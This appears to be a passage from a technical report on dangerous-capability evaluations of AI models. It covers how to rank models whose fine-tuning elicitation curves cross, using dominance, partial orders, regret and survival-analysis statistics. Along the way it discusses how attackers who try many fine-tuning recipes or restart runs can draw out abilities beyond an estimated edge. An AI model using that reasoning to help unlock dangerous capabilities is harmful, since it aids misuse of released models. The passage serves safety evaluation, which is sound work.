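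Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curve to one period's models and checked it against the next period's. On four of the six tests, the share of new models at or below the edge was within two points of the intended 98%. A two-point shortfall is still large, since a share of 96% means that twice as many models as intended were above the edge. Mathematics was less stable. In a related fit based on model size, the edge for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 0.03 to 0.94 between the earliest and latest dates in the data, although better pre-training may account for part of the rise.

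An evaluator could adapt the method by fine-tuning one model with many recipes at each budget and fitting an upper edge that about 2% of the scores exceed. This edge would depend less on a single lucky run than the maximum score does. The evaluator could also use it to tell when a test is out of date, because improved methods would put noticeably more than 2% of new recipes above it. But the method needs many runs, because only about ten of 500 runs at a given budget would lie above the edge. A dozen recipes would be far too few to locate it.

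The published curves can't replace an elicitation test. Their horizontal axis is pre-training compute, so they don't show how much fine-tuning it took to reach a score, and they cover ordinary benchmarks rather than dangerous abilities. The edge also depends on how many low-scoring models are in the collection. If it marks the top 2% of 1,000 models, adding 1,000 low-scoring models would lower it to the top 4% of the original group.

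Attackers could exceed even a well-estimated edge, because they are looking for the recipes that lie above it. Someone who tried 100 independent recipes from the same population would have an 87% chance of finding at least one above the edge. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a new kind of recipe could raise what is attainable with the same compute, and the curve would then be too low until somebody refitted it.

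## Ranking models whose curves cross

Many decisions about dangerous capabilities don't require a ranking. If a policy depends on whether a model has crossed a threshold, the evaluator only needs to compare that model's curve with the cut-off. For example, Models A and B both reach a cut-off of 0.60 when attackers have up to 10,000 labelled examples, so the policy applies to both regardless of how they rank.

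A developer needs a ranking when it has to divide a scarce resource, such as a red team's time, among several models. It also needs a comparison to claim that a new release adds little to the risk from models already public. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models was too limited for this, because OpenAI fine-tuned only gpt-oss.

### Dominance

One model dominates another if its curve is at least as high at every budget and higher at some. Suppose Model X dominates Model Y, so that $S_X(b) \ge S_Y(b)$ for every $b$. At the budget $T_Y(c)$, Model Y scores at least $c$, so X does too. Therefore

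$$T_X(c) \le T_Y(c)$$

for every cut-off that Y reaches. X scores at least as high at any fixed budget and needs no more examples for any cut-off. Its average score is at least as high under any weighting of budgets, and so is the expected harm, provided that harm never falls as the score rises.

Excess description length can still disagree, because a model that is already perfect has nothing to gain from training.

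A developer has a strong argument that releasing a new model adds little risk if an open model already dominates it, because the new model would not give attackers a higher score at any budget. This assumes that the evaluator found a good recipe for each model, since a better recipe for the new model might lift its curve above the open model's.

Noise can make dominance appear where there is none. If two equally good models have independent errors at four budgets, one measured curve will be above the other at all four about one time in eight. The chance is higher if errors tend to move a whole curve up or down. Noise can also hide dominance. If one model is truly 0.02 better at every budget and each score has an independent standard error of 0.03, its measured curve will be higher at all four budgets only about one time in five.

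### Where Models A and B cross

Between 100 and 1,000 examples, Model A gains 0.08 and Model B gains 0.35, which is 0.27 more. A starts 0.25 ahead, so B catches up $0.25/0.27 \approx 0.926$ of the way through the interval on the logarithmic scale. The curves cross at $100 \times 10^{0.926} \approx 843$ examples, where both models score 0.574.

Neither model dominates the other, and each of the usual rules can put either one first:

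| Rule | A ranks as more dangerous | B ranks as more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget score | budgets below 843 | budgets above 843 |
| Budget to threshold | cut-offs below 0.574 | cut-offs above 0.574 |
| Average score, logarithmic axis | 10 to 10,000 examples | 100 to 10,000 examples |
| Average score, linear axis | 10 to 1,000 examples | 10 to 10,000 examples |
| Area above a cut-off, logarithmic axis, 10 to 10,000 examples | cut-off of 0.30 | cut-offs of 0.45 and 0.60 |
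| Share of attackers, three groups | cut-off of 0.45 | cut-offs of 0.60 and 0.70 |

When two models' curves cross, the evaluator's choice of budget, cut-off or axis determines which model ranks as more dangerous, and the evaluator may not notice this.

The location of the crossing is itself uncertain. With independent errors of 0.03 in each model's score, the difference between the two has a standard error of about 0.042. The difference changes by 0.27 per tenfold increase in examples, so the standard error of the crossing point is

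$$\frac{0.03\sqrt{2}}{0.27} \approx 0.16$$

on the logarithmic scale. That is a factor of about 1.4 either way, or roughly 590 to 1,210 examples. Two standard errors give a range of about 410 to 1,900. At 1,000 examples, where B's true lead is 0.02, a single comparison would put A ahead about one time in three. Testing both models on the same questions should help, because some of the errors then cancel.

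Measuring the budget in compute instead of training examples also moves the crossing. Suppose each example takes twice as much compute on Model B as on Model A. The curves then cross where the compute is enough for 1,814 examples on A or 907 on B. An attacker with 1,000 labels and plenty of compute should choose B, but one with plenty of labels and only enough compute for 1,000 examples on A should choose A.

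### Crossings in real experiments

Whitney and colleagues compare a noisy copy of the label with the raw data, and the two curves are certain to cross. Each input $x$ is a string of $d$ random bits, and a fixed secret string $s$ picks out some of the positions. The label is 1 if the picked bits contain an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The noisy copy gives the same accuracy however much data the learner gets, while $d$ linearly independent examples of the raw bits are enough to solve for $s$ exactly.

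For $d = 20$, a learner with 20 random examples has a 29% chance of being able to solve for $s$. The chance is 97% with 25 examples and 99.9% with 30. The noisy copy is better well below 20 examples and worse soon after, and this change can't be predicted from the early scores.

Whitney and colleagues also found crossings in real data. These are the losses in their experiment with handwritten digits, where lower is better:

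| Representation | 60 examples | 31,936 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder trained on the digits | 0.70 | 0.13 |
| Network trained on photographs | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| Raw pixels | 1.54 | 0.10 |

The autoencoder ranks best at the first size and worst at the second. The network trained on photographs beats the raw pixels at both sizes, and it needed only 3,395 examples to reach the target loss of 0.1.

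In the language experiment, the best layer of ELMo changed as the data grew when layers were ranked by description length, but the middle layer had the lowest loss with both 461 and 474,838 examples. Its lead with 461 examples was small, with a loss of 0.74 against 0.75 for the next layer. The curves of the other two layers did cross, with losses of 0.75 and 0.87 on the smaller set and 0.17 and 0.09 on the larger one.

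Crossings between the curves of whole language models are closer to the problem of ranking dangerous models. In *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024), Lin, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on training sets that doubled in size from 200 to 1,638,400 examples. They tuned the learning rate and batch size, and averaged three runs for each result. In one comparison of four models, Cerebras-GPT-256M looked best at around 10,000 examples, but LaMini-GPT-124M, with about half as many parameters, did best on the full data.

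They also calculated how well an early ranking of the models predicted performance after fine-tuning on the full dataset. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect prediction:

| Basis for the early ranking | Mixed instructions | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | −0.11 | 0.07 | −0.49 |
| 1/512 of the data | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 1/8 of the data | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

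On summarisation, the models that did better before fine-tuning tended to do worse after it, which is a serious problem for anyone who ranks models by their scores without fine-tuning. Picking the best model was sometimes easier than ordering all 30. For example, on translation, the model that scored best with 1/512 of the data was almost as good as the true best model, despite the low correlation.

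These were small models on ordinary tasks, and Lin and colleagues measured loss, so the correlations may not carry over to tests of dangerous abilities. Their explanation for the shape of the curves is more general. They fit the loss after training on $D$ examples with

$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^\beta} + E.$$

Here $D_l$ represents what the model learned about the task in pre-training, $E$ is the loss it would reach with unlimited data, and $B$ and $\beta$ set the size and speed of the improvement. Two curves must cross if the model with the lower starting loss, $B/D_l + E$, also has the higher $E$. Pre-training on similar material can lower a model's starting loss without lowering its $E$.

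Lin and colleagues predicted rankings beyond the budgets they had tested by extending each model's curve. On log-log axes, the curve bends at small budgets and then becomes nearly straight. Their method trains each model on the largest subset the budget allows, then on half of it, and so on. It stops when a new point is far from the line through the earlier ones, and extends that line to the full dataset. At 1/512 of the data, this raised the correlations from 0.16, 0.35 and 0.65 to 0.46, 0.62 and 0.91, using at most twice the compute. *LENSLLM* (2025) compares a newer method with this one and four others, and reports strong results on three datasets.

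A correlation of 0.46 is still too low for a safety decision. Lin and colleagues also warn that their method gets worse if every feasible run is on the bent part of the curve. Dangerous-capability tests with 10 to 1,000 examples might well fall there. An evaluator who wants to rank models at 10,000 examples should therefore test them with that many.

### Publishing a partial order

An evaluator can rank only the pairs in which one model dominates the other, and report a crossing point for the rest. In the digits experiment, the network trained on photographs would rank above the raw pixels, and the autoencoder would have no fixed place relative to either. For Models A and B, the evaluator would report that A is more dangerous when attackers have fewer than about 590 examples, that B is more dangerous when they have more than about 1,210, and that the test can't separate the two models in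 between.

This keeps all the information that matters to the decision and lets readers apply their own assumptions about the attackers. If no plausible attacker has more than 500 examples, the crossing at 843 doesn't matter, because A dominates B over the whole relevant range. Attackers who can get both models don't need a ranking, because they can use A when they have fewer than 843 examples and B when they have more.

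With a partial order, somebody still has to decide which models the red team tests, and the order becomes hard to read as the number of models grows. Thirty models make 435 pairs, and many of the crossings may be too small or too uncertain to mean anything. An evaluator could leave out crossings at implausible budgets and treat gaps within the noise as ties, although both steps require judgement.

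### Weights, worst cases and regret

Evaluators who need a complete ranking can use a weighted average of each model's scores across budgets. *oLMpics* (2019), a study of what language models learn in pre-training, summarised each learning curve by its highest accuracy and by a weighted average. The weights fell linearly as the training set grew, because the study was mainly about what a model had encoded before fine-tuning. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 on the four measured budgets, the invented models A and B average 0.45 and 0.32, but B has the higher maximum, 0.85 to 0.60, so the two statistics rank them in opposite orders. Weights chosen to study pre-training also have no connection with the budgets of real attackers.

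An attacker budget distribution gives the weights a meaning, but with a firm cut-off the budget to threshold already ranks two models without one. The crossing causes trouble when the plausible cut-offs are on both sides of 0.574. Suppose an evaluator thinks that danger begins at 0.55 with probability $p$ and at 0.60 otherwise, and that attackers' budgets are spread evenly on the logarithmic scale from 10 to 10,000 examples. The expected shares of successful attackers are then

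$$A: 0.46p \qquad B: 0.38p + 0.33(1 - p).$$

Model A ranks first only if $p$ is above about 0.81. With the three-group distribution, model B ranks first for every $p$ below 1. The choice of distribution therefore has little effect on the ranking here, but somebody has to estimate both the distribution and $p$, and a developer could choose estimates that favour the model it wants to release.

Ranking models by their worst case doesn't require estimating how likely each budget is. The evaluator lists the plausible budgets and compares the highest score each model reaches at any of them. Since the best score so far never falls as the budget grows, this is the fixed-budget score at the largest plausible budget. With a maximum of 10,000 examples, B ranks first. The method suits open-weight models, because one capable group can publish a modified model for everyone. In other cases, the ranking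 depends too much on the largest budget. If that budget is 800 examples, A ranks first, but if it is 900, B does. The method also gives an attacker with 10,000 examples the same weight whether one in ten attackers has that many or one in a million.

Regret takes both ends of the range into account. Suppose a developer can afford to protect only one of the two models, and the protection makes that model unusable for attackers. The regret of a choice is how much higher an attacker scores than under the better choice. The largest regret from protecting each model is

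$$R_A = \max_b\,[S_B(b) - S_A(b)], \qquad R_B = \max_b\,[S_A(b) - S_B(b)].$$

If the developer protects A, the largest regret is at 10,000 examples, where attackers get 0.85 from B instead of 0.60 from A. If it protects B, the largest regret is at 100 examples, where they get 0.50 from A instead of 0.25 from B. Both regrets are 0.25, so the rule produces a tie.

Small changes in the assumptions break the tie. If the range ends at 5,000 examples, the regret from protecting A falls to 0.18, so the developer should protect A. The developer should protect B if harm grows with the square of the score, and A if harm grows with the square root. Suppose attackers can also use an unprotected third model that scores 0.40 at every budget. The largest regret from protecting B then falls to 0.13, because attackers with little data could have used the third model if the developer had protected A. The regret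 from protecting A is still 0.25, so the developer should protect B.

Regret is more useful when measured as a share of attackers than as a difference in scores. With evenly spread budgets and cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.60 both plausible, protecting A lets 33 percentage points more attackers succeed than necessary if the right cut-off is 0.60, while protecting B lets 8 points more succeed if it is 0.55. Protecting B is therefore the safer choice. It remains safer if 0.45 is also plausible, because its regret there is 27 points, still below the 33 for A. This method requires the developer to list the plausible cut-offs and estimate the attackers' budgets, but not to put a probability on each cut-off.

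### When runs of the same model differ

A firm cut-off settles the ranking only if each model has a single budget to threshold. When runs vary from seed to seed, each model has a spread of budgets, and crossings can return. Suppose an evaluator trains two further invented models six times each and records the training step at which each run reaches the cut-off:

- Model C takes 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps, and two runs have not reached the cut-off by step 10,000;
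- Model D takes 500, 600, 700, 800, 900 and 1,000 steps.

By step 400, two-thirds of Model C's runs have reached the cut-off and none of Model D's have. By step 1,000, all of D's have, while C is still at two-thirds. Medical researchers have the same problem when one treatment gives better survival at first and another does better later. According to *Crossing survival curves*, a comparison of statistical methods, crossings generally arise because survival times vary more in one group than in the other. Model C's step counts likewise vary more than Model D's.

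The standard way to compare survival curves is the log-rank test. Applied to training runs, it goes through the steps at which some run crosses and asks how many of C's runs would be expected to cross there if the models were the same. If $n_i$ runs are still going, $n_{C,i}$ of them belong to C, and $d_i$ runs cross, the expected number for C is $E_i = d_i n_{C,i}/n_i$. With $O_i$ as the number of C's runs that actually cross and $V_i$ as the variance, the test statistic is

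$$Z = \frac{\sum_i (O_i - E_i)}{\sqrt{\sum_i V_i}}.$$

At step 100, six of the 12 remaining runs are C's, so C's expected number of crossings is 0.5 and its observed number is 1. Up to step 400, C has 2.3 more crossings than expected. From step 500 to 1,000, it has 2.4 fewer. The two differences nearly cancel, so $Z$ is −0.08, which suggests no difference between the two models even though they behave very differently.

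*Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2015) measured this loss of power in simulations. With 100 patients in each group, no censoring and a late crossing, the log-rank test detected the difference 8% of the time, barely above its 5% false-alarm rate. Several specialised tests detected it every time. When the curves crossed early, the log-rank test also detected the difference every time, because the difference after the crossing was much larger than the one before it.

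With a late crossing, censoring 60% of the patients raised the log-rank test's power to over 99%, probably because it hid much of what happened after the crossing. An evaluator who stops all runs early could similarly get a clear result that describes only the part of the curve before the cutoff.

The specialised tests were fairly powerful even with 20 patients per group, but few evaluators can do 20 fine-tuning runs per model. The tests also check whether two curves differ anywhere, so a positive result doesn't show which model is more dangerous. *A Nonparametric Statistical Method for Two Crossing Survival Curves* (2021) has the same limitation, because its measure adds up the area between the curves regardless of which is higher. For the elicitation curves of A and B, the average gap by this measure is 0.16 on the logarithmic axis, although their average scores differ by only 0.07. The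 larger figure shows that the models behave differently, but it can't be used to rank them.

The restricted mean can rank them. It is the average time to the event, with every time longer than a chosen horizon $L$ counted as $L$. If $G(b)$ is the share of runs that have not reached the cut-off by budget $b$, the restricted mean is

$$\mu(L) = \int_0^L G(b)\,db.$$

With a horizon of 1,000 steps, the restricted mean is 500 for C and 750 for D, so C looks easier to elicit. With a horizon of 10,000, C's mean is 3,500 and D's is still 750. The order changes at a horizon of 1,750 steps, so the restricted mean has the same weakness as the other summaries. *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* suggests the restricted mean for crossing curves and advises researchers to choose the horizon in advance on clinical grounds. For an elicitation test, the natural horizon is the largest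 number of steps a plausible attacker could run.

Medical evidence for the restricted mean is mixed. *Which test for crossing survival curves?* (Dormuth, Liu and colleagues, 2022) applied 11 tests to 18 cancer trials with crossing curves. Two tests based on the restricted mean found a significant difference in three trials, and the most sensitive test did so in eight. The log-rank test found none, but the researchers had looked for trials where it had already failed to find a difference. Nobody knows in how many of the 18 trials the treatments really differed.

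Klinglmüller, Fellinger and colleagues (2025) simulated trials in which the true difference was known (*A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials*). In most scenarios, tests based on the restricted mean were less powerful than weighted log-rank tests, whose results are harder to interpret. The researchers add that typically no single statistic can fully describe how two survival curves differ.

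An attacker can restart a training run, unlike a patient, who can't start treatment again. If an attacker stops every run of Model C after 400 steps and tries again with a new seed, four of six attempts succeed, and a success takes an average of $(100 + 200 + 300 + 3 \times 400)/4 = 450$ steps. Model D takes an average of 750 steps, and stopping its runs earlier raises that average. C is therefore the more dangerous model for an attacker who can restart, although a restricted mean with a horizon of 10,000 steps makes it look almost five times as hard to elicit as D.
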